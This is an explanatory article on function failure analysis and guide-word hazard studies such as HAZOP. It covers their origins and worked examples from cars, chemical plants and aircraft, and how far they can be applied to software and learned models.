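# Function failure analysis and guide-word hazard studies of software, including learned models

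## Hazards, software failures and predictive analysis

Function failure analysis and guide-word hazard studies are methods for predicting how a system could go wrong before anyone builds or uses it. Analysts list what the system is supposed to do, ask the same few questions about each item, and trace the causes and effects of every departure they identify from the intended behavior. The best-known guide-word method, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), comes from the chemical industry of the 1960s. Related methods are common in the aerospace, car and rail industries, and engineers also apply them to software.

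MammoBot, a robot under development at the University of York, uses two arms to hold patients with little upper-body strength in position for breast X-rays, because radiation keeps staff from standing beside them. When the imaging ends, the arms go slack for the few seconds before helpers take over. An analyst applying the guide word "early" to this step would ask what happens if the arms slacken before the imaging is over. A patient who cannot hold herself up would lose her support, even though no part of the robot had broken. In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) analysed the design using prompts like this and a second method, STPA, described below. Many of the hazards they found came from mistimed or premature actions and from people misreading the state of the system.

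### Hazard, failure and intent

A hazard is a system state that can lead to harm in some circumstances. Practising engineers find it surprisingly hard to distinguish hazards from accidents. *The Principled Design of Computer System Safety Analyses* (Pumfrey, 1999), a York doctoral thesis that developed a guide-word method for computer systems, describes a training exercise about a level crossing. Most participants named the collision of a train with a road vehicle as a hazard, but the collision is the accident. For Pumfrey, the hazards are the situations that could lead a train or vehicle to enter the crossing, or stay on it, when it should not.

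Ippolito and Wallace (1995), in *A Study on Hazard Analysis in High Integrity Software Standards and Guidelines*, also use a railway crossing, but place the hazard slightly later, when the car and train are both on the track. Neither choice is wrong, because a chain of causes runs from the first mistake to the crash, and someone has to decide which link to name and manage. Pumfrey concedes that this decision is as much about management as about engineering. He offers the useful guideline that once a hazard exists, normal events can lead to an accident. Oil on a staircase is a hazard in this sense because a person who does not look down can slip on it.

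Leveson and Thomas (2018) add in the *STPA Handbook* that a hazard should be something the designers can control. For a nuclear plant, the hazard is the release of radioactive material, which the engineers can control, unlike the wind or the position of the nearest city. "Aircraft in flight" is not a hazard, even though flying aircraft sometimes crash, because an aircraft has to fly to be useful.

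"Failure" is a more contentious word. Pumfrey distinguishes four standards for judging it: the system's original behaviour, its design, its specification, and what its makers intended. Reliability engineers mostly use the original behaviour because they want to know how often new faults appear in service. Pumfrey chooses intention, the broadest of the four, because a system can reliably carry out unsafe actions if its specification was wrong.

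A flow is material or information passing from one part of a system to another. The design intent of a function or flow is what it is supposed to do, and a deviation is a way it could depart from that intent. A cause is a condition that comes before a deviation or failure and contributes to it. An effect is a condition that results from either.

The loss of the Mars Polar Lander, as Leveson and Thomas recount it, shows why the choice of standard matters. Sensors in the spacecraft's legs signalled touchdown so that the software could shut off the descent engines. Unfolding the legs also produced false signals. Engineers expected those signals, but nobody had put them into the software requirements. The software was already running when the legs unfolded, because its developers wanted to spread the load on the processor. It shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface.

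Leveson and Thomas argue that no component failed in this accident. On Pumfrey's definition there was a failure, because the intent was to land the craft intact, and the search for causes leads back to the people who wrote the requirements. Pumfrey reports that Leveson regards this way of talking as a reliability engineer's approach that leaves out broader safety concerns. The disagreement is partly about the word "failure", but it also affects which hazards an analyst can find. An analyst who looks only for departures from the written specification cannot identify how this accident could happen, while one who looks for departures from intent might, by asking what would happen if the shutdown command came early.

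### Why software needs its own treatment

Many safety methods were developed for equipment that breaks. A Gresham College lecture traces them to chemical plants and oil refineries where people operated the valves and pumps by hand. The usual problems were corroded pipes and sticking valves, and the safety of a plant depended on the reliability of its parts. Engineers can count how often valves stick and calculate a failure rate.

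Ippolito and Wallace note that hardware errors are often random and result from age or poor workmanship, while software is subject only to design faults. A failure caused by a mistake in specification, design or implementation is called a systematic failure. It recurs whenever the triggering conditions recur, in every copy of the program. Running a second identical copy therefore does not protect against it, and a good service record is weak evidence of how the software will behave in new conditions. A columnist in Communications of the ACM gives the example of the Ariane 4 rocket's guidance software, which was safe in that rocket but led to an explosion and the loss of a satellite when engineers reused it in Ariane 5.

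Pumfrey found that very few of the established methods include any structured search for systematic failures. His evidence is a worked example in the standard American handbook on fault trees, which analyses how a pressure tank might burst. The analysis considers that someone may have installed or set the timer wrongly, but not that someone may have installed or calibrated the pressure switch wrongly. The tank analysis is otherwise serviceable, but the same gap in an analysis of software would leave out nearly all the failures that matter, because systematic failures dominate in software.

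Software also differs in that it causes injury only when a machine or a person acts on its output. It cannot catch fire or release toxins; in the columnist's phrase, it "simply releases bits". An analyst therefore has to trace information from the program to the brake, the valve or the nurse reading the screen. Ippolito and Wallace name three ways software hazards may arise: developers design the software badly, the software sends incorrect information, or it fails to send information when it should. The last two describe information flows and are already close to guide words.

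A survey by MacKenzie, summarised by Pumfrey, estimated that computer-related incidents had killed 1,100 people worldwide, give or take 1,000, by the end of 1992. It attributed about 92% of the deaths to the interaction between people and computers, 4% to physical failures of computer equipment, and 3% to software failures. The figures are old and the error margin is nearly as large as the estimate, but they suggest that hazard analysis should cover how people interact with the software as well as the program itself.

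The columnist goes further, claiming that none of the hundreds of software-related accidents encountered in nearly 40 years of work came from faulty implementation of requirements that were correct, complete and safe. This is one engineer's reading of accident reports, and it depends heavily on the word "complete", since many bugs can be redescribed as missing requirements. But if the claim is even roughly right, testing a program against its specification will miss most causes of accidents, and the effort belongs earlier, when people decide what the software must do.

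### Predicting and confirming

Analysts use predictive analysis to set requirements for a design by supposing failures in advance, and confirmatory analysis to give evidence that the finished design meets its safety requirements. Pumfrey illustrates the difference with an imaginary car in which a sensor counts the teeth of a wheel on the gearbox shaft, a control unit turns the count into a speed, and an automatic gearbox uses the speed to choose a gear. In predictive analysis, before anyone has chosen a sensor, an analyst can suppose that the speed data are lost, see that gear changes would suffer, and require a warning to the driver. In confirmatory analysis, once the car exists, an analyst can list the known ways the chosen sensor fails and check that the warning appears.

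Real projects use both predictive and confirmatory analysis, in a sequence Pumfrey describes as "outside in". Predictive analysis sets limits on how the parts may behave. Designers then choose or build the parts, many already on the market with a known record, and confirmatory analysis shows that they are no worse than the limits allow. Pumfrey blames many cases of confusion and poor practice on people losing track of which findings are suppositions and which are facts. Strictly speaking, even the "known" effects in a confirmatory analysis are predictions, since only a test or an accident shows what happens.

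The case for early safety analysis is largely about cost. Shefa and Topcu (2025), in *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods*, cite earlier figures for the cost of correcting a fault, which rises from about six times a base figure during conceptual design to a hundred times during development and a thousand times in production or testing. These round numbers are best treated as a rule of thumb.

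Methods also differ in the direction of reasoning. Inductive analysis works forward from a cause to its effects, while deductive analysis works back from an unwanted effect to its causes. The table classifies five methods by direction and main use. The STPA entry extends Pumfrey's scheme, since his thesis does not cover that method.

| Method | Where analysts start | Direction | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
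| Function failure analysis | Supposed failures of each function | Cause to effect | Predictive |
| HAZOP | Supposed deviations in each flow | Back to causes and forward to effects | Predictive |
| FMEA | Known ways in which each component fails | Cause to effect | Confirmatory, though usage varies |
| Fault tree analysis | One unwanted event | Effect to cause | Both |
| STPA | Losses and hazards | Mostly effect to cause | Predictive, also usable on finished designs |

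Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) examines a system component by component. For the speed sensor, one failure mode is a noisy signal with too many pulses. The control unit then calculates too high a speed, the gearbox may select too high a gear, and the engine may stall. Pumfrey treats FMEA as confirmatory, while Shefa and Topcu class it among early-stage methods. Both usages exist because the name covers dozens of procedures. In the car industry, "predictive FMEA" usually means function failure analysis. Confirmatory FMEA fits software poorly because it relies on records of how components fail, such as how bearings crack, and new code has no such records.

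A fault tree starts from an unwanted event and branches downwards through its causes, which are joined by AND if several must occur together and by OR if any one is enough. For example, "no speed data reaches the gearbox controller" can be caused by a broken wire, failed electronics, a dead sensor or a sensor mounted too far from the wheel. These branches are all joined by OR because the car has no spare sensor. If engineers know how often each basic event occurs, they can calculate the probability of the top event. During design, they can also start with a tolerable rate for the top event and divide it among the parts below. They have no comparable rate to use for a systematic software fault.

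STPA, or System-Theoretic Process Analysis, treats safety as a control problem. Analysts name the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. They draw the system as loops in which controllers, human or automatic, send commands and receive feedback. Then they look for commands that would be unsafe in some context, such as an automatic braking command during a normal take-off, and for reasons why a controller might issue them. Leveson and Thomas list four ways a command can be unsafe: not giving it causes a hazard; giving it causes a hazard; it comes too early, too late or out of order; or it stops too soon or lasts too long. STPA therefore also relies on a short fixed list of prompts, although its inventors present it as an alternative to the older methods.

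### Learned models, and the question

All of these methods were developed for systems that people had designed piece by piece. A learned model is software whose input-output behaviour was fitted to data by training rather than written by programmers. To make a program that spots pedestrians, developers collect many pictures and label each one by whether it contains a pedestrian. They then take a general formula with many adjustable numbers, often millions or more, and run a procedure that changes the numbers little by little until the formula's outputs mostly match the labels. The result can work very well on pictures it has never processed. But a reviewer who opens the file finds only the numbers, with no written rule such as "a pedestrian is an upright shape with legs".

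Like other software, a learned model does not wear out, and its failures are systematic because they come from the data, the labels, the training procedure or the choice of task. Deviations are difficult to identify because a deviation is a departure from design intent, and the developers know only in general terms what they want. No document specifies the right output for every picture.

People are already applying guide words to such systems. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes an exercise for people who must judge the safety of advanced AI. They have 90 minutes, without automated help, to find unrecorded objections to the case in front of them, using HAZOP guide words such as "partial", "deferred" and "assumed".

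That exercise assumes that a fixed list of prompts can help find a hazard nobody had thought of, which seems odd. According to Pumfrey, most projects identify hazards by consulting a checklist of those already known in the field, and nobody can find a hazard on a checklist unless someone has put it there. A list of guide words is even shorter. "Early" and "late" were in use for software decades before anyone thought of a robot that supports patients during X-rays, and neither word mentions patients, robots or falling. How can such a list help find a new hazard, and can it still do so when nobody wrote down how the software should behave?

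## Function failure analysis: three questions asked of every function

In function failure analysis, also called functional failure analysis, an analyst asks, for each function of a system, what would happen if the system did not perform it, performed it when it was not needed, or performed it incorrectly. The analyst does not have to know how such a failure could happen or which parts will perform the function, so the work can begin when the design is little more than a statement of what the system is for.

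Pumfrey describes four steps:

1. Identify the functions from a suitable description of the design.
2. For each function, suggest specific failures, using three prompts: "function not provided", "function provided when not required" and "function provided incorrectly".
3. Work out the effects of each failure, if necessary at several levels, from the function itself up to the whole system.
4. Record any action needed to improve the design.

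Ideally, analysts start with the broadest functions and pass the results down as requirements on the more detailed design. They can then repeat the analysis on the functions of each subsystem.

### The vehicle speed sensor

Pumfrey's imaginary car from the previous section shows how the steps work. Its sensor produces a pulse for each tooth edge that passes. The control unit calculates the speed from these pulses, and the engine controller, dashboard and automatic gearbox use that speed. The table follows Pumfrey's analysis of the two controllers.

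| Supposed failure | User of the speed data | Effect | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not provided | Engine controller | Loses one way of cross-checking engine load and crankshaft speed | No significant safety effect |
| Not provided | Gearbox controller | Changes gear late and less accurately; the car may be hard to drive in stop-start traffic | Potentially hazardous; the design must detect the loss and warn the driver |
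| Provided when not required | Both | No meaning, because each controller takes a reading only when it needs one | None |
| Provided incorrectly | Engine controller | Loses some ability to detect errors | No significant safety effect |
| Provided incorrectly | Gearbox controller | Unpredictable; may change gear unexpectedly or choose an unsuitable gear | Potentially hazardous and perhaps undetectable; check the failure rates of the components |

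Losing the same signal has little effect on the engine controller, which uses the speed only to check other measurements. But the gearbox controller uses speed as one of its main inputs for choosing a gear, so losing it is potentially hazardous. An analyst who wrote a single row for "speed signal lost" would have missed this difference.

Pumfrey does not accept a dead speedometer as sufficient warning, so the analysis also produces a requirement to detect the loss of the speed signal and light a transmission warning. This is harder than it looks because the control unit treats the car as stationary when the gap between pulses exceeds a set limit, and a dead sensor produces no pulses. Pumfrey suggests comparing the measured speed with the engine's speed and load. If the engine is working hard while the car appears to be stationary, its power is probably moving the car and the sensor has failed.

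Incorrect data can be harder to catch than missing data. The control unit can reject pulses that arrive faster than the car's top speed allows, or a change in speed that the engine and brakes could not produce. These checks would catch a sudden jump to an impossible speed, but probably not a reading that is steadily ten per cent too high.

### Hard cases for the three questions

An analyst may have to interpret each question in several ways. "Not provided" is easy to apply to a function that responds to a demand, as when the driver presses the pedal and the brakes do not act. But much control software repeats a calculation many times a second. It can miss one result, miss results repeatedly, or stop for good, and Pumfrey notes that these cases may have quite different effects. One missed result may have no noticeable effect on a machine that would become unstable if every third result were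 missing.

"Provided when not required" covers brakes that act without a command, an intended action that happens twice, and a calculation that repeats too fast. The question makes no sense for some continuous functions, such as an air traffic control system keeping aircraft a minimum distance apart, because they are always required.

The question did not apply to the speed sensor for a different reason: the controllers fetch readings when they need them. If designers later made the control unit send readings unprompted, it could send an unwanted one, and the analyst would have to ask the question again. An entry of "not applicable" therefore needs a reason beside it.

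Asking about both absence and unwanted action matters because a safeguard against one can cause the other. *A new approach to software safety using STPA* (Thomas, 2017) describes an Airbus A320 accident involving thrust reversers, which redirect engine thrust to slow an aircraft after landing. Deployment in the air is dangerous, so software blocked it until the aircraft met conditions meant to show that it had landed, including a load of 6.3 tons on each main landing gear strut and a wheel speed of at least 72 knots. On this unusual landing, the software blocked the reversers until nine seconds after touchdown, and the pilots could not override it. The aircraft ran off the runway, crashed and caught fire.

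An analyst who considered only unwanted deployment would have approved of this software. Analysts find the danger when they ask what happens if reverse thrust is not provided on landing, or if the block operates when it is not required.

Pumfrey calls "provided incorrectly" a catch-all that needs careful interpretation in each new context. It can mean that a function starts at the wrong time, lasts too long, does only part of its job, acts unevenly or has unwanted side effects. The question names none of these possibilities, so the result depends heavily on which ones the analyst thinks of. HAZOP guide words, the subject of the next section, list some of them separately.

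The UK Ministry of Defence's *Functional Safety Analysis*, a guide for military projects, also uses a longer list. It has separate entries for degraded performance, bad timing and human error, such as doing the right things in the wrong order. It also includes normal performance, which none of Pumfrey's three questions covers. For example, a powerful radar working as designed can injure someone standing too close.

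The boundaries between the categories are loose. The Ministry classifies a ship being able to turn to port but not to starboard as absence of function, though "provided incorrectly" would fit as well. This rarely matters, since the categories are meant to help analysts think of such failures.

### The aerospace form: functional hazard assessment

Aircraft makers call the method functional hazard assessment. Pumfrey found the best description of it in an appendix to *ARP4761 Guidelines and Methods for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process* (1996), a recommended practice from the engineering standards body SAE International. SAE published the current revision, *ARP4761A Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft*, in December 2023. Manufacturers may use it to show regulators that a design meets certification rules, although SAE accepts that other processes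 may be equally effective. The guidelines exclude security threats, and separate documents cover the safety of aircraft already in service.

Under ARP4761A, engineers assess the functions of the whole aircraft and then those of each system. The aircraft-level assessment can start very early because its results do not depend on how designers implement the functions. Engineers can set out the functions as a tree. In an example that the UK Ministry of Defence takes from ARP4761, the top level includes "control thrust", "control flight path" and "control aircraft on the ground". The last branches into lower-level functions, including "decelerate aircraft on the ground".

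For each failure, the assessment also considers the phase of flight, the weather, any loss of warnings to the crew, and abnormal conditions such as a loss of hydraulic power. In the braking example, if the aircraft cannot slow down during a landing or an abandoned take-off, and the crew has had no warning, it leaves the runway at high speed. The example classes this as catastrophic. If braking is lost without warning during taxiing, the aircraft collides at low speed with a building, vehicle or another aircraft, which the example classes as major.

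A crew that knows about the loss before landing can choose a more suitable airport, alert the emergency services and prepare the passengers, which reduces the classification to hazardous. During taxiing, a crew that knows can steer clear of obstacles, so the loss has no safety effect. The Ministry's data sheet labels all four cases "unannunciated" (without warning), but the crew's actions in the last two make sense only if a warning came. The same failure therefore falls into four of the five severity classes, depending on the phase and on what the crew knows.

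The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, defines the classes and their probability limits in the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024).

| Severity class | Typical effects | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew; some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 (no calculation needed) |
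| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins; possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Crew can no longer be relied on to do every task; serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion |

These figures are averages. Engineers can calculate them by dividing the number of occurrences they expect over the life of all aircraft of a type by the total hours those aircraft will fly. If 1,000 aircraft each fly 50,000 hours, they fly 50 million hours in total. A catastrophic condition exactly at the limit would then be expected to occur 0.05 times, which means about a one in twenty chance of it happening at all. The FAA also requires that no single failure be able to cause a catastrophic condition, however unlikely that failure is.

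Software is hard to fit into this arithmetic because engineers have no failure rate for a design mistake. The FAA addresses this with development assurance, a planned set of checks for errors in requirements, design and implementation. The severity class determines how rigorous the checks must be, from level A for catastrophic conditions to level E for conditions with no safety effect. For flight software, setting this level is the main practical result of the assessment.

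Classifying a failure too mildly can weaken the safety work that follows. Mbaye, Hulse and colleagues point out in *Towards Computational Functional Hazard Assessment (CFHA)* that later safety work takes its requirements, its list of top-level hazards and its level of rigour from this first assessment. If the assessment is poor, engineers can test the aircraft thoroughly against the wrong requirements and still end up with an unsafe design.

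### Why engineers confuse it with FMEA

Function failure analysis and FMEA, the component-by-component method, both work forward from a failure to its effects and produce similar tables. Pumfrey thinks this is why most authors treat function failure analysis as a type of FMEA and seldom describe it separately. Car engineers add to the confusion by calling it "predictive FMEA" and often dropping the word "predictive".

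Published procedures make the distinction even less clear. The generic FMEA that Shefa and Topcu describe starts by breaking down the system's functions and allows failure modes of "components or functions". Analysts then identify the part-level causes of each failure, such as a cracked bearing, and assign scores for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, which they multiply to rank the risks. The three questions of function failure analysis require neither part-level causes nor scores.

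The speed sensor shows why the two analyses are worth keeping separate. In the function failure analysis, the effect of losing speed data was late and inaccurate gear changes. Pumfrey's FMEA of the same car starts from a known fault, a sensor that gives no signal. The control unit then calculates a speed of zero, and the gearbox may select too low a gear, which could lock the wheels or damage the transmission. This effect is considerably worse than late gear changes, but the analyst can find it only by knowing that this design turns a missing signal into a false zero, so that "not provided" at the sensor becomes "provided incorrectly" at the gearbox.

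The FMEA also shows that the low gear could do this harm only if the engine-load check and the gearbox's mechanical interlocks failed at the same time. From the early analysis alone, an engineer would have known that the gearbox needed protection from lost data, but not how a real sensor's failure would challenge that protection.

Aircraft certification relies on a similar pairing. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), a meeting in September 2019 led to a document about Boeing's assessments of the 737 MAX. The document explained how the aircraft-level and system-level assessments related to each other, and how a separate analysis, working up from individual failures, verified them. The board accepted the explanation.

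### Functions that nobody lists

The main weakness of function failure analysis is that the analyst asks the three questions only about functions already on the list. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that hazard identification may be incomplete if the system description omits "subsidiary or non-obvious functions".

The list of functions is also hard to write. Mbaye and colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center find that ARP4761A gives very little detail on how to identify functions, and that experts often produce different lists. Identifying functions is even harder for new kinds of aircraft. A drone for fighting wildfires might watch the fire on one flight and deliver supplies on the next, which require different functions. With an established type of airliner, engineers can at least start from the lists for earlier models.

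Analysts usually respond by widening the list. The Ministry tells them to include warnings, protective devices, tasks that human operators perform, and functions that limit the damage when something else fails. Because these secondary functions do not contribute directly to the system's purpose, engineers easily overlook them. The software that blocked the A320's thrust reversers was one such function. The FAA similarly treats the loss of a warning as a failure condition in its own right, to be classed as major unless the manufacturer can show otherwise. It also expects manufacturers to assess false alarms.

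Listing every function separately still misses some combinations of failures. Shefa and Topcu consider functional hazard assessment poorly suited to failures caused by interactions, such as electromagnetic interference between devices with no intended connection. The FAA asks engineers to examine each function alongside related ones, because two failures that are minor or major on their own can be catastrophic together. This helps when engineers already know that the functions are related, but a physical or electrical connection absent from the functional description is much harder to find this way. The Ministry advises using other methods for hazards that come from components or their location.

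Engineers also need to revise the list as the design develops, which they may fail to do in practice. The 737 MAX had a software function called MCAS, which could automatically push the aircraft's nose down and contributed to fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation authorities, found in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that engineers had not consistently updated the functional hazard assessment and had not identified how changes to MCAS might add to the crew's workload.

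Boeing's assessment documents did include "uncommanded MCAS function", which is the question "provided when not required" applied to MCAS. The American accident investigator, the NTSB, found in 2019 that the pilots in the accidents had not responded as Boeing's assessments assumed. Boeing had based those assumptions on FAA guidance. It had asked the right question about the right function, but the answer depended on a prediction about how quickly pilots would recognise a fault and what they would do next.

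The FAA's 2024 guidance asks manufacturers to check such predictions by verifying that the crew will notice a warning and can reasonably be expected to act in time. Manufacturers should consult pilots and human-factors specialists, and use simulators or flight tests where the situation is complex. They should also consider what happens if the crew responds late or not at all.

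## Guide words and deviations: from chemical plants to computers

HAZOP teams study flows instead of functions, and they use at least seven guide words, compared with the three questions used in function failure analysis. They also look for the causes of each deviation, which can save work later. Pumfrey points out that analysts who don't look for causes have to assume that every failure they list can happen, and engineers who guard against all of them may make the design needlessly complicated.

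ICI, then a major British chemical company, developed the method to check designs for new plants. Trevor Kletz, later the company's safety adviser, traced it to 1963, when three people met three days a week for four months to study the design of a phenol plant. At first they asked about alternatives to each design choice, but they later asked instead how the plant might deviate from the design.

### The team and the drawing

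HAZOP is the only method in Pumfrey's survey that is strictly a team activity, and its guidelines typically cover choosing and running the team at as much length as the analysis. A team for a new chemical plant has about six members. Design engineers explain the plant and advise on what changes would cost. Commissioning engineers, who install new plants and start them up, contribute their experience of early problems. Operators and maintenance engineers ask how they would shut the plant down or repair it safely. At least one expert from outside the project joins, mainly to suggest deviations and propose alternatives to undesirable features. A leader chairs the meetings and a recorder writes down the conclusions. Textbooks differ on whether the recorder should join the debate.

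BSI's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2001), the British edition of the first international standard on the method, recommends a team of four to seven people, because larger teams work more slowly. The leader should not be closely associated with the project, and the team always needs the viewpoints of both a designer and a user. A designer can explain how a deviation might arise, but may not know how it would affect the people running the plant.

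The team works from the piping and instrumentation diagram, which shows the plant's vessels, pipes, valves and instruments. Pumfrey describes teams starting as soon as this drawing exists. BSI says the best time for the study is just before the designers freeze the design, when there is enough detail to answer the team's questions. By then some of the most important choices are hard to reverse, so engineers planning a large plant may also hold an earlier study of the flow sheet, which sets out the order of the chemical reactions.

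The gas that escaped at Bhopal, India, in December 1984, killing at least 1,750 people, was an intermediate product in the manufacture of pesticides. Pumfrey notes that a factory can make the same products from the same raw materials without producing that gas, by running the reactions in a different order. A team would have to raise this option at the flow-sheet stage, since a study of the finished pipework would probably lead only to better valves and alarms.

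### Combining a guide word with an attribute

A flow in a pipe has attributes such as pressure, temperature, flow rate and composition. The basic rule of HAZOP is that an attribute combined with a guide word gives a deviation. "More" means little on its own, but a team can discuss "more pressure". The table gives the standard guide words for process plants, with meanings and examples from Pumfrey and BSI.

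| Guide word | Meaning | Example in a process plant |
|---|---|---|
| No, or none | No part of the intention is achieved | Nothing flows when it should |
| More | A quantity is too large | Higher pressure, temperature or flow rate |
| Less | A quantity is too small | Lower pressure, temperature or flow rate |
| As well as | The intention is achieved, with something extra | Water, air or oil in the flow |
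| Part of | Only some of the intention is achieved | One component of a mixture is missing |
| Reverse | The opposite of the intention happens | Liquid flows backwards |
| Other than | Something different happens instead | The wrong material arrives, or the plant is starting up or under maintenance |

BSI adds "early" and "late" for clock time, and "before" and "after" for the order of events. The team skips combinations that make no sense, such as "reverse temperature", and should list every meaning of those that have several.

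Most of these words have a counterpart in function failure analysis. "No" corresponds to "function not provided", while "more" and "as well as" cover some cases of "function provided when not required". "Other than" is a catch-all, like "function provided incorrectly", but it has fewer cases to cover because the other guide words are more specific. Specific guide words are particularly useful for software. Pumfrey found no good published guidance on what "provided incorrectly" means for a program, and analysts most commonly took it to mean a wrong value. They could then overlook a correct value that arrived at the wrong time. A team is less likely to miss this if its list includes "early" and "late".

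### The hydrocarbon feed line

Pumfrey adapts a worked example by Kletz in which a pipe carries liquid hydrocarbon from storage to a settling tank, and from there towards a reactor. One pump moves the liquid while a spare stands by. A controller adjusts a valve on the pipe according to the level in the tank.

The leader chooses a pipe, and the designers explain what should happen in it. The team then applies each guide word to each attribute of the flow. For every deviation, members look for causes, work out what would happen to the plant, and consider whether the existing safeguards are good enough. If a deviation has both a plausible cause and a hazardous effect, they look for a change to the design or the operating procedures, decide whether the change is worth its cost, and make someone responsible for it. They repeat this for every other pipe. Afterwards, someone checks that the agreed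 changes have been made.

| Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flow | Storage has no hydrocarbon to send | Reactor loses its feed; polymer forms in the heat exchanger | Ensure good communication with the storage area; fit a low-level alarm to the settling tank |
| No flow | Pump fails because of a motor fault, loss of power or corrosion | Same as above | Low-level alarm covers this |
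| More flow | Level control valve sticks open, or someone bypasses it by mistake | Settling tank overfills | Fit a high-level alarm; check the size of the overflow; lock the bypass when it is not in use |
| More pressure | A valve is closed while the pump is running | Pipe is under full pump pressure | Fit a kickback (a return line) to the pumps |
| More temperature | Storage is too hot | Pressure rises in the pipe and the tank | Fit a high-temperature warning at the storage tank |

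Pumfrey's version has the level control valve failing "to open", but only a valve that stays open would overfill the tank.

Here the word "more" leads to three deviations with unrelated causes, because the team applied it separately to flow, pressure and temperature. Two of the causes require no broken equipment, since a person can open the bypass by mistake or close a valve while the pump is running. The low-level alarm covers both causes of lost flow because it responds to the falling level in the tank, whereas better communication with the storage area would not help if the pump failed.

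The tank already has an overflow to guard against overfilling, but the team still asks whether the overflow is large enough. BSI advises teams to explore and record a hazard even when some protection against it exists, because the protection may be inadequate or may fail.

Pumfrey regards the recommended changes as the most important result of a study. BSI does not consider finding solutions a primary aim, and says the project manager and study leader should agree beforehand whether the team will propose any. Under either approach, the changes may bring new hazards. The kickback on the pumps, for example, creates a flow that was not on the original drawing, and someone needs to apply the guide words to that too. BSI therefore advises project managers to consider recalling the team before making significant changes.

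### Recording what turned out to be harmless

Many teams used to write down only the hazardous deviations, a practice called recording by exception. Pumfrey reports that complete recording has largely replaced it. Teams now list every deviation they discussed and explain why they judged any of them acceptable.

One purpose is to provide evidence of what the team considered. If "reverse flow" is missing from a record by exception, a reader cannot tell whether the team considered it and found no danger, or forgot to discuss it. BSI adds that a later team may have to repeat the work. Recording the reasons also helps when the design changes. A team might accept reverse flow in the feed line because a non-return valve prevents it. If an engineer later proposes to remove that valve, the record shows which conclusion no longer holds.

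Complete records can be very long. *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (Guiochet, 2016) applied guide words to design diagrams of robots. In one study, of a mobile factory robot, the diagrams contained 122 messages between the robot and the people around it. The analyst considered 2,196 possible deviations of those messages and found 87 worth interpreting in detail, and 36 led to a recommendation. Most entries in a complete record of such a study require no action, and BSI accepts recording by exception as a minimum when time or resources are short.

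### What corresponds to a pipe?

To use HAZOP on software, analysts need something to examine in place of the pipe. Pipes are an obvious choice in a chemical plant because they are physical objects, the drawing shows them, and the same few attributes apply to nearly all of them. Hydrocarbon leaves the storage tank when it flows to the settling tank, but a program can send the same reading to ten places, send it twice, or keep using it after it is out of date. Software also has no direct equivalents of pressure and temperature.

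ICI avoided the problem in its own method for computer-controlled plants, Computer Hazard and Operability Studies (CHAZOP), which consisted of a checklist compiled from the company's database of incidents and accidents. From 1988, engineers applied it to all new computerised controls on ICI's sites, answering general questions on topics such as the power supply and who could alter the program. Pumfrey considers these questions too general for analysing computer safety more widely. The checklist also contains no rule for generating deviations from the design being studied. BSI considers the name HAZOP inappropriate for checklist methods.

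J. V. Earthy was the first person outside ICI to suggest HAZOP for computer systems, in a short 1992 paper. Earthy proposed starting with the connections between the processor, the storage devices and other equipment, which are the closest physical counterpart to pipes. Analysts would then move on to data-flow diagrams, in which arrows represent data passing between processing steps. Earthy offered no guide words, but did state that the analysis is valid only if the diagram accurately represents the system as built. Engineers can walk round a plant and compare its pipes with the drawing. A data-flow diagram is harder to check, because one arrow may stand for many lines of code.

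Burns and Pitblado (1993) proposed three linked studies. The first is an ordinary HAZOP of the plant that the computer will control. The second covers the computer's signals and actions, using the guide words "no", "more", "less" and "wrong". The third covers the information people receive and the actions they take. Studying the plant first helps because the team then knows which signals could cause harm. On the feed line, for example, it would already know that the low-level alarm has to work when the pump fails. Pumfrey objects that it is unclear whether the signals are those inside the computer or those passing between it and the plant. The proposal also relies on documents such as finished control programs, which do not exist at the early stage for which Burns and Pitblado intended the method.

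Chudleigh and Catmur (1992), at the engineering firm Cambridge Consultants, gave the most specific of these early answers. They examined each arrow on a data-flow diagram and supplied a table showing which guide words apply to which attributes. They also applied guide words to the processing steps. This produces some duplication, since a faulty calculation usually shows up as a wrong value on the outgoing arrow, but it may help the team notice a step that does something harmful without sending any data.

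Fencott and Hebbron chose a longer unit, the "response thread", which lists everything a system must do in response to an event. When a driver presses a brake pedal, a car might have to apply the brakes and light the brake lamps. An analyst who follows the whole thread can ask what happens if the lamps light but the brakes do not act, which is easy to miss when studying each signal alone. Fencott and Hebbron also stressed the choice of "property words", which express what matters about each response, and developed separate guide words for each property.

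These proposals spread slowly. In January 1995 Ippolito and Wallace reported finding no documentation supporting HAZOP as a software hazard analysis technique, although a 1991 draft international standard that they listed recommended it for software. Their description of HAZOP includes a checklist of questions for engineers to work through, such as "How can it happen?", but no guide words.

### The standards and their present status

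A draft of Defence Standard 00-56, the UK Ministry of Defence's general standard on safety management, named HAZOP as a method that the Ministry could require, but British defence contractors did not yet have suitable instructions for applying it to computers. According to Pumfrey, this was a serious problem. The Ministry set up a panel from the military and related industries, and later hired Cambridge Consultants to write a guide.

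The result was Defence Standard 00-58, first published as the UK Ministry of Defence's *Hazop Studies on Systems Containing Programmable Electronics Part 1* (1996). It was for contractors who chose to use HAZOP to meet Defence Standard 00-56, and also served as a guide to studying any other system. The revised edition, *HAZOP Studies on Systems Containing Programmable Electronics* (2000), has separate chapters on attributes, guide words and interpreting combinations of the two. A companion volume of guidance contains example studies of a helicopter's on-board diagnostics and a collision avoidance system.

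Felix Redmill, Morris Chudleigh and James Catmur, the standard's main authors, expanded on it in a book, *System Safety: HAZOP and Software HAZOP* (1999). Pumfrey, who commented on drafts of the standard, reports that the book answers several criticisms that the standard's final version left unresolved. It allows analysts to use other sets of guide words.

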